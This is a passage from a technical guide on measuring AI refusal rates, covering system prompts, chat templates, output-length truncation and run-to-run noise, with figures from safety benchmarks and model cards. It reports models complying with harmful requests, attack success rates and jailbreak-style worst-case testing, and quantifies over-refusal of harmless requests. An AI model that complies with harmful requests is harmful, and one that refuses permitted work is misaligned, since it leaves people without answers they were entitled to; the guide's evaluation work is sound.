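| None, with the default removed from the template | No system turn |

Llama 3.2's chat template writes the current date into the system turn unless the evaluator supplies one, so the same script sends slightly different text each day. The changing date probably has little effect on most refusals, but it prevents an exact rerun. Qwen3's template leaves reasoning on unless the evaluator passes a setting to turn it off.

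Printing the text from inside the test script is safest, because a separate check can miss a fault in the script. The evaluator should also convert the final tokens back into text. Some scripts apply the template and then tokenize the result with default settings, which can add a second start-of-text marker that the printed template doesn't show.

With a hosted model, the provider assembles the prompt string and the evaluator can't print it. Most APIs do return the number of input tokens with each response. If a one-word message counts as 40 tokens, the provider has probably added something. A normal count is weaker evidence that nothing was added, since the provider could exclude its additions from the count.

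Providers' documentation can also change. The Anthropic *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated June 9. According to its June 11 changelog entry, a previous version described the initial form of the company's safeguards for frontier model development, which had included the hidden prompt changes. An evaluator who relies on such a document should save a dated copy.

### Two models that swap places

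Xie and colleagues normally ran *SORRY-Bench* without a system prompt. To see how much this mattered, they also tested five models with a prompt that stressed safety and another that asked only for helpfulness. In two of the models, for example, the harmful compliance rate varied with the system prompt.

| System prompt | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 18% |
| Safety | 9% | 11% |
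| Helpfulness only | 11% | 15% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama without a system prompt, but Llama looks safer with either system prompt. Under the safety prompt, the two models differ by only about nine of the 440 requests, so chance could explain the reversal there. Chance is much less likely to explain Llama's own drop from 22% to 9%, a difference of nearly 60 requests.

The helpfulness-only prompt halved Llama's rate even though it didn't mention safety. Perhaps any system prompt makes the input look more like the conversations in which Meta trained the model to refuse, but the comparison can't test that explanation. Whatever the cause, a generic default system prompt such as Qwen2.5's could also affect the rate, so reports should include it.

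Models also differ in how they receive a system prompt. Gemma 7B's published template has no system turn and returns an error if the evaluator supplies one. The usual workaround is to put the text at the start of the user's message. Llama 3 has a separate system turn, so the same system prompt would reach the two models in different forms. This could account for some of the difference in their responses, so evaluators should record where they put the prompt as well as its wording.

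These results are from 2024, on models that are now old. They are still good evidence that a ranking can depend on the system prompt, but estimating the size of the effect requires tests of newer models.

### Running a chat model without its template

Leaving out the chat template is usually a testing mistake. When Xie and colleagues removed it, Llama 2 7B's rate of compliance with 440 harmful requests rose from 14% to 44%, while Llama 3's barely changed.

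The increase probably occurs because developers train refusals on conversations with markers. Without the markers, the model receives a bare sentence and may continue it as it would any other text. The 44% is relevant to a worst-case test of downloaded weights, but it is wrong as an estimate of ordinary use. An evaluator who made this mistake would also conclude that Llama 2 7B was more permissive than Llama 3 8B, when the opposite is true with the template.

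Llama 3's refusal rate hardly changed, so a plausible rate doesn't show that the template is correct. Reading ten or twenty raw responses, with special tokens left in, is more informative.

| What the responses or decoded input contain | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The response extends the user's sentence or adds similar requests | The template is missing |
| The response starts by writing the assistant's opening marker | The input ends before the assistant's turn |
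| The response ends properly, then continues with an invented user message | The software doesn't recognise the model's stop token |
| The input has two start-of-text markers | The script added special tokens twice |
| The markers appear as several ordinary tokens each | The template belongs to another family of models |

None of these signs is conclusive, so the evaluator should compare the tokens the script sent with those the model's own template produces. They should match exactly, apart from deliberate changes.

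Testing a model with published results is another way to check the whole script. Xie and colleagues report 13.86% for Llama 2 7B under their usual settings. If a rerun with the same requests, settings and judge gives a figure near 44%, a missing template is the first thing to look for.

### Claude with and without its app's prompt

Anthropic now publishes a similar comparison for its current models. The Anthropic *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results through the API without a system prompt and on claude.ai, the company's consumer app, with a near-final version of the app's prompt. Neither condition included the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. A test of the live products wouldn't isolate the effect of the system prompt, because the API and the app can also treat flagged requests differently, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes.

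The single-turn tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful requests where the response didn't facilitate the harm. Subtracting it from 100% gives the harmful compliance rate. The figures below come from Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1, which repeats the results for Opus 5.

| Model | Harmful compliance, API | Harmful compliance, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
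|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |

Harmful compliance was lower on claude.ai than through the API for every model, and over-refusal was higher. The ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 also reversed, as it did for Llama and Gemma. Fable 5.1 had the higher harmful compliance rate of the two through the API and the lower rate on claude.ai.

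For Opus 5, the columns differ in thinking as well as in the system prompt. Its API results combine runs with thinking on and off, while claude.ai offers the model only with thinking on, so some of the drop from 3.66% to 1.46% could come from thinking. Fable 5.1 always thinks, so its comparison is cleaner, and its drop is more than twice as large. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next release in November, so the Fable 5.1 figures describe the previous model.

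Much of Fable 5.1's higher failure rate through the API comes from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make the injection safer. The app's system prompt made such responses much less common. Anthropic calls its grading deliberately conservative, and many of the responses it counted as failures discouraged drug use. A judge that accepted harm-reduction advice would probably have found a smaller gap between the API and the app.

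### Larger effects in longer conversations

Anthropic also tests whether a model holds its position over several turns. Staff write a description of a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic reports these pass rates for Opus 5, with margins of error in percentage points.

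| Subject | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 86% ± 4 | 99% ± 2 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 69% ± 9 | 90% ± 9 |
| Election integrity | 91% ± 4 | 91% ± 5 |

On single harmful requests about child safety, Opus 5 scored 100% in both conditions, which left no room for the app's system prompt to improve the result. In longer conversations, the scores differed by 13 points. An evaluator who ran only the single-request test would have concluded that the prompt made no difference.

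The system prompt seems to help most with problems it addresses directly. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic added instructions about self-harm, including ones to avoid naming methods, keep replies concise where appropriate and leave diagnosis to professionals. The pass rate on self-harm is 21 percentage points higher in the app than through the API. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic added an instruction not to describe self-harm as effective, and the pass rate is 94% in the app and 60% through the API.

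These gains may be somewhat overstated. Anthropic wrote the new instructions to correct weaknesses it had seen in testing. If it then measured the improvement on the same scenarios, the prompt had an advantage it wouldn't have in unfamiliar conversations. Scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen when it wrote the prompt would give a fairer estimate.

Businesses that use the API don't inherit the claude.ai prompt, so the results matter to them too. Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress. A counselling service that relied on the 90% figure and launched Opus 5 with a prompt about its opening hours could get results closer to 69%.

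### What a safer prompt costs

A system prompt can lower harmful compliance just by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend testing over-refusal alongside *SORRY-Bench*.

The cost was small for Opus 5. Per 10,000 requests of each kind, the move from the API to claude.ai went with 220 fewer harmful responses and 38 more over-refusals. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common harmful requests are. Let $h$ be their share of the traffic, $\Delta_H$ the fall in harmful compliance and $\Delta_O$ the rise in over-refusal. The number of extra over-refusals for each harmful response avoided is

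$$\frac{(1-h)\,\Delta_O}{h\,\Delta_H}$$

If 1% of requests are harmful, Opus 5 refuses about 17 harmless requests for every harmful one it refuses, Fable 5.1 about 7, and Sonnet 5 about 37. Leaving 17 people without an answer about medication may be acceptable to withhold one set of instructions for a serious crime, but not to withhold a rude joke.

Anthropic's harmless requests are all on sensitive subjects, so the formula applies only to traffic on those subjects. Requests about recipes or spreadsheets would rarely trigger a refusal under either condition, so counting them in the traffic would overestimate the number of extra refusals.

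An average over-refusal rate can also hide a rise on one subject, so a company that adds a safety instruction should check over-refusal on the subject of that instruction. For disordered eating, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's harmful compliance fell from 4.31% to 0.57% in the app, with no over-refusals in either condition.

### Choosing which prompts to test

An evaluator testing a finished product should copy its prompt word for word. Anthropic uses the product's own prompt for both Claude Code and claude.ai. A company with several products needs a separate rate for each before weighting the rates by use. A refusal rate doesn't measure whether the model obeys the other rules in the prompt.

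Testing without a system prompt is useful for comparing models, because it doesn't favour developers who write good prompts. It also reflects how the model behaves for API customers who don't send one. But it isn't a neutral setting for every model, because some may have been trained mostly on conversations that include a system prompt. For open-weight models, the evaluator also has to decide whether to keep the chat template's default system prompt. Keeping it matches what most people who download the model will run, while removing it makes the comparison more uniform.

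A developer whose customers write their own system prompts needs to test with several. The developer could collect 20 typical ones, with the customers' permission, and run every request under each. With *SORRY-Bench*'s 440 requests and *XSTest*'s 250 harmless questions, that takes 13,800 responses at one per combination. If only the average across prompts matters, the developer could instead assign one of the 20 prompts at random to each request, which takes 690 responses. Each prompt would then cover only about 35 requests, which is too few to compare the prompts with each other.

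An outside evaluator who can't get real prompts can still cover some of the range with four conditions.

| Condition | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| No system prompt, with any template default removed | The model's behaviour without instructions |
| The template's default or a one-line helpfulness prompt | A minimal set-up by a developer |
| The shipped prompt, or a realistic product prompt | Ordinary use of that product |
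| A prompt that stresses safety | How far instructions can lower harmful compliance, and at what cost |

For a worst-case test, the evaluator should add prompts that try to weaken refusals. The safety prompt is irrelevant to that test, because an attacker who can write the system prompt would leave it out.

If some conditions give similar rates, the evaluator can report one rate and state the range. If two models swap ranks between conditions, the report should show both rankings, because averaging across conditions would produce a ranking that might not apply to any actual user.

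Comparing results across model versions requires more care, because companies often change the model and the system prompt together. For the same model, Fable 5, Anthropic reported a harmful compliance rate on claude.ai of 1.49% in its July card and 0.46% in its September card, while the API rate stayed at 3.06%. Anthropic attributes differences between cards to routine evaluation updates. A revised system prompt could also explain why only the claude.ai rate changed, but the cards don't establish this.

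Fable 5.1's 0.47% is no improvement on the newer figure for Fable 5, though comparing it with the older figure would suggest that the new model had cut harmful compliance by two thirds. The 1.46% for Opus 5 on claude.ai is the same in both cards, so Anthropic may not have repeated that test. If the app's prompt changed between the Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 tests, part of Fable 5.1's advantage over Opus 5 in the app would come from the newer prompt.

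A developer who updates both the model and the prompt can separate their effects by testing three combinations: the old model with the old prompt, the new model with the old prompt, and the new model with the new prompt. Comparing the first two shows the effect of the model, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the prompt. If the new prompt relies on features that the old model lacks, changing the model first is the only practical order. Otherwise, testing the old model with the new prompt as well would show whether the new prompt works equally well on both models.

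The Anthropic *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower harmless response rate than for Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances. The claude.ai system prompt had partly corrected the same weakness in Opus 5, so API customers without a similar prompt could see a larger change than people who use the app.

Model names can also obscure which system prompt was used. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran the harmlessness tests without those safeguards. Where the harmlessness section of its model card distinguishes the two names, "Mythos 5.1" means the API without a system prompt and "Fable 5.1" means claude.ai. On self-harm conversations, Mythos 5.1 scored 60% and Fable 5.1 scored 94%, a gap that readers could easily attribute to the models instead of the system prompts.

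## Setting the maximum output length

Unlike temperature and the system prompt, the maximum output length usually doesn't change what a model is likely to write, because the software samples each token from the same probabilities whatever the limit is. It can still change the measured refusal rate if it cuts off a response before the judge can see how it ends.

### Three ways a cut-off changes the label

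In some responses to harmful requests, the model first refuses and then complies. If the limit cuts the response off between the two parts, the judge reads only the refusal. In other responses, the model opens with "Sure, here is an overview" and declines to give details a few paragraphs later, so under a short limit the judge reads only the friendly opening. A reasoning model can also use up its tokens on thinking before it writes any answer.

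The effect of the length limit depends on the judge. The table applies to a keyword judge that searches the whole response for refusal phrases and a content judge that looks for usable harmful help.

| Full response | Judge | Label if cut off early | Label if complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines, then complies | Keyword | Refusal | Refusal |
| Declines, then complies | Content | Refusal | Compliance |
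| Sounds willing, then declines | Keyword | Compliance | Refusal |
| Sounds willing, then declines | Content | Refusal | Refusal |
| Thinks at length, then declines | Keyword | Often compliance | Refusal |
| Thinks at length, then declines | Content | Refusal, or no valid label | Refusal |

Under greedy decoding, a higher limit adds text to the end of a response without changing the beginning. The extra text can add a refusal phrase but can't remove one, so raising the limit can lower the rate of harmful compliance measured by this keyword judge but can't raise it. With a consistent content judge, the measured rate stays the same or goes up, because the extra text can add harmful help but can't remove it. Two evaluators using different judges could therefore raise the limit on the same model and report changes in opposite directions.

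### HarmBench's 512 tokens

In *HarmBench*, a test of attacks on language models, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that the number of generated tokens could change attack success rates by up to 30% when the judge only searched for refusal phrases. They considered comparisons between earlier papers "effectively meaningless" because those papers had used different limits.

Their definition of the attack success rate includes the limit. For $N$ attack prompts $x_i$ that aim at a harmful behaviour $y$,

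$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\left(f_T(x_i),\, y\right)$$

where $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's greedy response, up to $T$ tokens long, and $c$ is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in it and 0 otherwise. Mazeika and colleagues fixed $T$ at 512, which they considered long enough for the rate to settle. They also trained a version of Llama 2 13B as a judge that would be less sensitive to length.

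| Test of the judge | Refusal phrases | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | 69.9% | 93.2% |
| Accuracy on responses that refuse, then comply | 45.2% | 95.7% |
| Accuracy on random harmless paragraphs | 28.2% | 98.0% |

The last row helps explain why keyword judges handle cut-off responses badly. A harmless paragraph seldom contains an apology, so the keyword judge usually counts it as a successful attack, and it would do the same with half a page of unfinished thinking.

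These accuracy tests didn't use cut-off responses, so they are only indirect evidence that the trained judge is less sensitive to length. Even a perfect judge can label only what the model wrote before the cut-off. Mazeika and colleagues don't count vague or very short examples of a harmful behaviour as successes, so a response that stops just after it promises to give instructions would probably count as a failed attack.

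### What 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens cut off

*HarmBench* limited outputs to 512 tokens, half of what *SORRY-Bench* allowed in the same year. Newer models often write more, and output length varies widely between models.

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on conversations in which a user plans to treat a serious illness without a doctor. It allowed 2,000 tokens per response, turned thinking off where possible and recorded why each response stopped. Only 4 of 12,000 responses reached the limit, all from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Leaving out the four affected conversations raised the share of Gemini's conversations with unsafe guidance from 97.2% to 97.4%.

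Their figures on response length also give a rough idea of what shorter limits would have done. English text averages about three words for every four tokens, so 128 tokens hold about 96 words, 512 hold about 384, and 1,024 hold about 768.

| Model | Middle half of responses | Cut off at 128 tokens | Cut off at 512 | Cut off at 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 126–176 words | Over 75% | Under 5% | None |
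| Claude Opus 4.6 | 195–224 words | Over 75% | Under 5% | None |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 221–408 words | Over 75% | 25–50% | Under 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 444–696 words | Over 75% | Over 75% | 5–25% |

With a limit of 128 tokens, the judge could tell whether most of these responses open with a refusal, but little else. At 512, it would read nearly all of Grok's responses in full but very few of Gemini's, so the same limit would affect the models unequally. At 1,024, truncation would be a serious problem only for Gemini.

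The longest Gemini response was 1,079 words, which should have needed only about 1,450 tokens. Four responses still reached the 2,000-token limit, possibly because hidden thinking used the remaining tokens.

### Reasoning models that never reach the answer

A reasoning model's thinking and its visible answer often share one token limit. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, the usual mistake is to copy the limit from a test of models that answer without thinking first. The reasoning model then reaches the limit while it is still thinking, and the script scores the missing answer as wrong.

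*The Coupling Tax* (2026) measures how the output limit affects accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 512 tokens for thinking and answer together, accuracy was 99.0% on responses that finished and 31.8% on those that didn't. Harder problems take more tokens, which probably explains part of the gap. With 128 tokens, nearly all the cut-off responses had no answer at all.

The share of answers cut off by the limit varies between models. In *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of language and national identity in models' answers, GLM-5.1 completed about 23% of its answers under a fixed limit, while MiniMax-M2.7 completed about 80%. After the researchers turned thinking off for both models and raised the limit for MiniMax, GLM completed 95% and MiniMax 99%.

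Recent tests of reasoning models allow far more than 1,024 tokens. *DiffAdapt* (2025) first ran each model with a generous limit, such as 32,000 tokens, and then set the final limit near the longest response. The final limit for Qwen3-4B was 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME 2024, so a limit that suits a model on one set of prompts can be much too short on another. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) allowed 65,536 tokens, and only 31 of 45,000 responses reached that limit.

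None of these tests measured refusals, and few published safety tests include the share of responses that were cut off. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports this share for 14 models on harmful requests, over-refusal and other tests. The table shows seven of the models. The middle column compares how often a content judge labelled cut-off and finished responses safe.

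| Model | Harmful requests: cut off | Share safe, cut-off minus finished | Harmless requests: cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 22.9% | −44 points | 0.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% | −12 points | 0.2% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 13.8% | −28 points | 1.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.0% | −26 points | 0.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 12.0% | −40 points | 0.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 11.6% | −25 points | 9.5% |
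| Mistral Nemo | 0.9% | −8 points | 0.0% |

The limit cut off far more responses to harmful requests than to harmless ones, perhaps because many of the harmful requests were jailbreaks that asked for a long story or dialogue. Several models that don't reason, such as Gemma 3 27B, also had many responses cut off.

The most extreme case came from a test of whether models stick to a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one. In the first run, 95.7% of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's responses reached the output limit, which would have made the run nearly useless for measuring how the model responds to pressure. When Wang and colleagues reran the test with a limit of 24,287 tokens, the share fell to 8.1%.

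### Scoring the responses that were cut off

Suppose an evaluator sends 200 harmful prompts to a reasoning model. The model refuses 150 and fulfils 10, and the output limit cuts off the other 40 before an answer appears.

| How the evaluator treats the 40 | Refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them in the total as a separate category | 75% | 5% |
| Leaves them out | 94% | 6% |
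| Counts them as refusals | 95% | 5% |
| Lets a keyword judge label them, and it finds no refusal phrases | 75% | 25% |

The model behaves the same way in every row, but the refusal rate varies by 20 percentage points and the harmful compliance rate varies by a factor of up to five.

Leaving out the 40 assumes that they would have turned out like the other 160. Wang and colleagues' results are evidence against this. In 13 of their 14 models, the judge labelled cut-off responses to harmful requests safe less often than finished ones. Jiang and colleagues found that unsafe responses from reasoning models tended to be longer than safe ones. Refusals are often short, while instructions need more text. Excluding cut-off responses will therefore tend to make a model look safer than it is.

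If $a$ of $n$ prompts end in a completed refusal and $c$ responses are cut off, the refusal rate without a limit must lie between

$$\frac{a}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a+c}{n}$$

assuming the labels on the finished responses are right. In the example, this gives 75% to 95% for refusals, and the same reasoning gives 5% to 25% for harmful compliance. The width of the range always equals the share of responses cut off, so reporting that share tells the reader how much the missing text could matter.

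Wang and colleagues use a narrower measure. They multiply the share of responses cut off by the difference in safe-response rates between cut-off and complete responses, and call the result a conservative upper bound on the effect of truncation. For Gemma 3 27B, 12.0% times 26 points is about 3 points. This product equals the change in the overall safe-response rate if the evaluator excluded the cut-off responses. It is an upper bound on the error only if completing those responses would change their safe-response rate by no more than 26 points. In principle, the error for Gemma could be as large as 12 points.

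The judge labels a response unsafe if any part of it gives practical help with harm, even if warnings follow. More text could therefore change a response's label only from safe to unsafe, so the measured harmful compliance rate is a minimum, apart from ordinary mistakes by the judge.

### Limiting the thinking instead of the whole response

An evaluator who must limit response length can end the thinking early and reserve a separate allowance for the answer. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) tried this on capability tests. On one task, a limit of 512 tokens for the thinking and answer combined cut off all of Qwen3-14B's responses. When the thinking was ended after 512 tokens and the answer was allowed 1,500 more, only 3% were cut off. The second setting also allowed more tokens in total, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from ending the thinking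 early.

Forcing models to answer early lowers their accuracy somewhat on capability tests. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), models averaged 76.9% when they could finish and 71.7% when they had to answer after 1,500 tokens of reasoning. The effect on refusals may be smaller. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) cut off the thinking of four open-weight reasoning models at different points and sampled eight final responses from each point. They measured disagreement on a scale from 0, when all responses had the same outcome, to 1, when refusals and compliance were evenly split. A prompt with 95% refusals and 5% compliance would score 0.19. After only 20% of the thinking, average disagreement was already below 0.2 for every model.

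Ri and colleagues conclude that later thinking rarely changes whether the model refuses. If so, evaluators who end the thinking early and then ask for an answer should measure a refusal rate close to the one after full thinking. But responses that share the same opening thoughts could agree with each other and still differ from the response after full thinking, so evaluators should compare the early and full-thinking responses on some of the prompts.

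Turning thinking off altogether is riskier. Ri and colleagues found that this changed the majority outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. With thinking on, three of the models complied more often, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more often. An evaluator who turns thinking off to avoid cut-off responses may therefore measure a different configuration from the product's, so thinking should be on in the test if it is on in the product.

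Results on longer thinking are mixed. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more computation for reasoning, and the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, with important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) varied the thinking budget of several open-weight models. More thinking generally helped the models resist instructions hidden in text, but their results on *SORRY-Bench*'s harmful requests stayed about the same.

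Jiang and colleagues found that R1 models became safer than usual both with a single forced sentence of thought and when the software kept them thinking for up to 10,000 tokens. Since shorter and longer thinking both helped, the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation. The method used to limit or extend the thinking may also matter, so a report should describe it.

### Raising the limit until the rate settles

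The evaluator should save the stop reason for every response, which most APIs return alongside the text. A short check can then count the responses that reached the limit:

```python
LENGTH_STOPS = {"length", "max_tokens"}  # names vary by provider
cut = sum(r["stop_reason"] in LENGTH_STOPS for r in responses)
print(f"{cut} of {len(responses)} cut off ({cut / len(responses):.1%})")
```

The count should be separate for each model and set of prompts. In Wang and colleagues' tests, averaging over harmful and harmless requests would have made the problem with harmful requests look about half as large for most models.

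If the limit cuts off more than about 1% of responses, the evaluator should raise it. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing capability benchmarks, uses 1% as its threshold for an adequate rerun. This threshold also makes sense for refusals, because the missing text could change the refusal rate by at most 1 percentage point. A test of very rare failures needs a stricter threshold, since the 1% of responses that are cut off could contain more harm than all the rest.

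The invented test might develop like this, with a content judge labelling the finished responses.

| Limit in tokens | Refused | Fulfilled | Cut off | Possible refusal rate | Possible harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 150 | 10 | 40 | 75–95% | 5–25% |
| 2,048 | 166 | 22 | 12 | 83–89% | 11–17% |
| 8,192 | 170 | 28 | 2 | 85–86% | 14–15% |
| 32,768 | 170 | 28 | 2 | 85–86% | 14–15% |

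The harmful compliance rate levels off by 8,192 tokens. Leaving out the responses cut off at 512 tokens would have given a rate of 6%, less than half the final figure.

The two remaining responses may never end. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, 25 of the 31 responses that reached 65,536 tokens had begun repeating the same text exactly. Wang and colleagues attribute Qwen3 30B-A3B's high cut-off rate to a similar fault, in which the model fills its output with stacked accent marks. A higher limit won't fix such responses, so the evaluator should count them separately.

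Raising the limit sometimes reduces the share of responses cut off without eliminating the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) reports that one reasoning model still had 22% of its responses cut off at 4,096 tokens on a sample of 50 mathematics problems. For another model at a lower limit, the share cut off was 30% on a sample of 50 problems and 36% on the full set. A small pilot can therefore suggest a starting limit, but the evaluator should still check how many responses are cut off in the full run.

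Starting with a high limit is usually simpler, because the evaluator can shorten the saved responses to see what a limit of 512 or 1,024 tokens would have given. The limit doesn't affect the token probabilities, so the shortened responses are equivalent to those from a run with a lower limit, provided nothing tells the model how many tokens it has. Responses that end naturally use no more tokens under a higher limit. If a response was cut off, the evaluator can't tell from the saved text what a higher limit would have added.

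Rerunning only the prompts whose answers were cut off can bias a test that samples at random. Suppose a prompt produces a short refusal half the time and a long harmful answer the other half. The evaluator keeps every refusal but replaces each cut-off answer with a new response, which is again a refusal half the time. The measured rate of harmful compliance is then 25% instead of 50%. An evaluator who has downloaded the model's weights can avoid this bias by continuing each cut-off answer from its saved tokens, but for a hosted model it is safer to rerun every prompt.

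A test of ordinary use should keep the product's output limit, because that limit determines what customers see. If customers can ask the model to continue, the test should include those requests. An attacker would certainly ask the model to continue, so a worst-case test needs the highest limit available.

If some responses are still cut off, the report should give the range of possible refusal rates as well as the main rate. A model whose refusal rate could be anywhere from 75% to 95% can't be ranked against one that finished every response and refused 88% of the prompts.

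## Telling a settings effect from run-to-run noise

A refusal rate can change between two runs of the same test with identical settings. Before attributing a change to temperature or a system prompt, an evaluator needs to know how much the rate varies between such runs. Random sampling, the hardware that runs the model, and the judge that labels the responses all contribute to this variation.

### Labels that change across twenty runs

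Larsen's study of refusals at four temperatures also measured how often repeated runs disagree. The 876 harmful requests came from HarmBench and an older collection, AdvBench. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each temperature, for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

Larsen summarises each prompt with a Safety Stability Index. If $n_c$ of a prompt's $N$ responses have label $c$, the index is

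$$S = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

For one request for copyrighted material, 11 of the 20 responses complied partially, 7 complied fully and 2 refused, so the index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8. The index measures only consistency, so a model that fulfils a harmful request every time gets the maximum score of 1.

The flip rate is stricter, because a single response with a different label is enough for a prompt to count.

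| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Between 18% and 28% of prompts flipped at least once in the 20 runs. The last column isn't comparable with the others, which cover five runs each, because every extra run is another chance to flip. A prompt that gets an unusual label 1% of the time has a 5% chance of flipping in five runs and an 18% chance in twenty. Flip rates should therefore be reported with the number of runs.

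The flip rate also depends on the choice of prompts. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 about copyright were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A test with fewer copyright requests would probably have had a lower flip rate.

For Llama, the flip rate rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Sampling causes most of the flips at temperature 1, but it can't cause those at temperature 0, because greedy decoding involves no random draws.

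### Why temperature 0 doesn't repeat exactly

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, adding the first 4 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and the same happens with the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

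Real chips keep more digits, but a language model needs a huge number of additions for each token. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the chip's programs split up their sums differently depending on batch size. The same request can therefore get slightly different token scores depending on what else the server is doing. If the top two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is most probable, and everything after that token may differ too.

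*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, rejects the popular explanation that nondeterminism comes from parallel processors finishing in a random order. When a model generates text, the same batch of requests normally gives the same result every time, but users can't control which batch their request joins.

The post demonstrates the effect with a large Qwen3 model, which produced 80 different texts in 1,000 greedy responses to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". All 1,000 responses were identical when the model ran with batch-invariant kernels, which are replacement programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a separate test with a smaller model, the better version of these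 kernels increased the time for 1,000 short responses from 26 seconds to 42 seconds.

Most differences in wording don't change the label. *Exact on Paper* (2026) measured how often texts and grades changed between runs on ordinary graded tasks. Restarting the server changed 24.6% of the texts but only 1.4% of the grades, and sending the same requests in a different order changed 29.0% of the texts and 1.7% of the grades. The grader gave identical results when it rescored the same outputs, so it didn't cause the changes in grades. With the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, restarts changed no texts.

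Customers of a hosted model can't switch that mode on themselves. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025), Atıl, Aykent and colleagues ran five hosted models ten times on eight tasks, using settings that should have been deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% across runs. Fixing the seed doesn't solve this problem, because the seed controls only the random draws.

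### From 0.51% to 0.16%

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), accepted at an ICML workshop, directly tested whether batching changes refusals. The study began with three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, which answered the same prompts with greedy decoding in batches of different sizes. The automated scorer's label changed in 0.51% of the safety tests and 0.14% of the knowledge and reasoning tests.

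A manual review of 63 of the apparent changes then found that only 17 were real. The others were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the scorer no longer recognised. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at roughly 0.16%, although applying 17/63 to 0.51% gives 0.14%. Only one person did the review. It covered only cases where the label had changed, so it could lower the rate but not raise it by finding changes the scorer had missed.

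To check the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 of the suspect cases on one server. The labels flipped in 22 with vLLM's normal kernels and in none with the batch-invariant ones. These cases were chosen because they had flipped before, so 22 in 55 isn't an estimate of how often labels flip in general.

Larsen's flip rates of 5% to 12% at temperature 0 are many times higher than 0.16%, partly because the two studies count differently. Llama's flip rate and average index imply that any two of its greedy runs disagreed on about 2.5% of prompts, which is half its flip rate over five runs. Larsen also used three labels, and merging partial compliance with refusal cut the flip rate over all 20 runs from 24.9% to 11.4%, averaged across the models. If merging them had a similar effect at temperature 0, two runs of Llama would disagree on a little over 1% of prompts. That is within the range found in Kadadekar's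 larger comparison of 15 models, where 0% to 2.39% of safety labels changed before any manual review.

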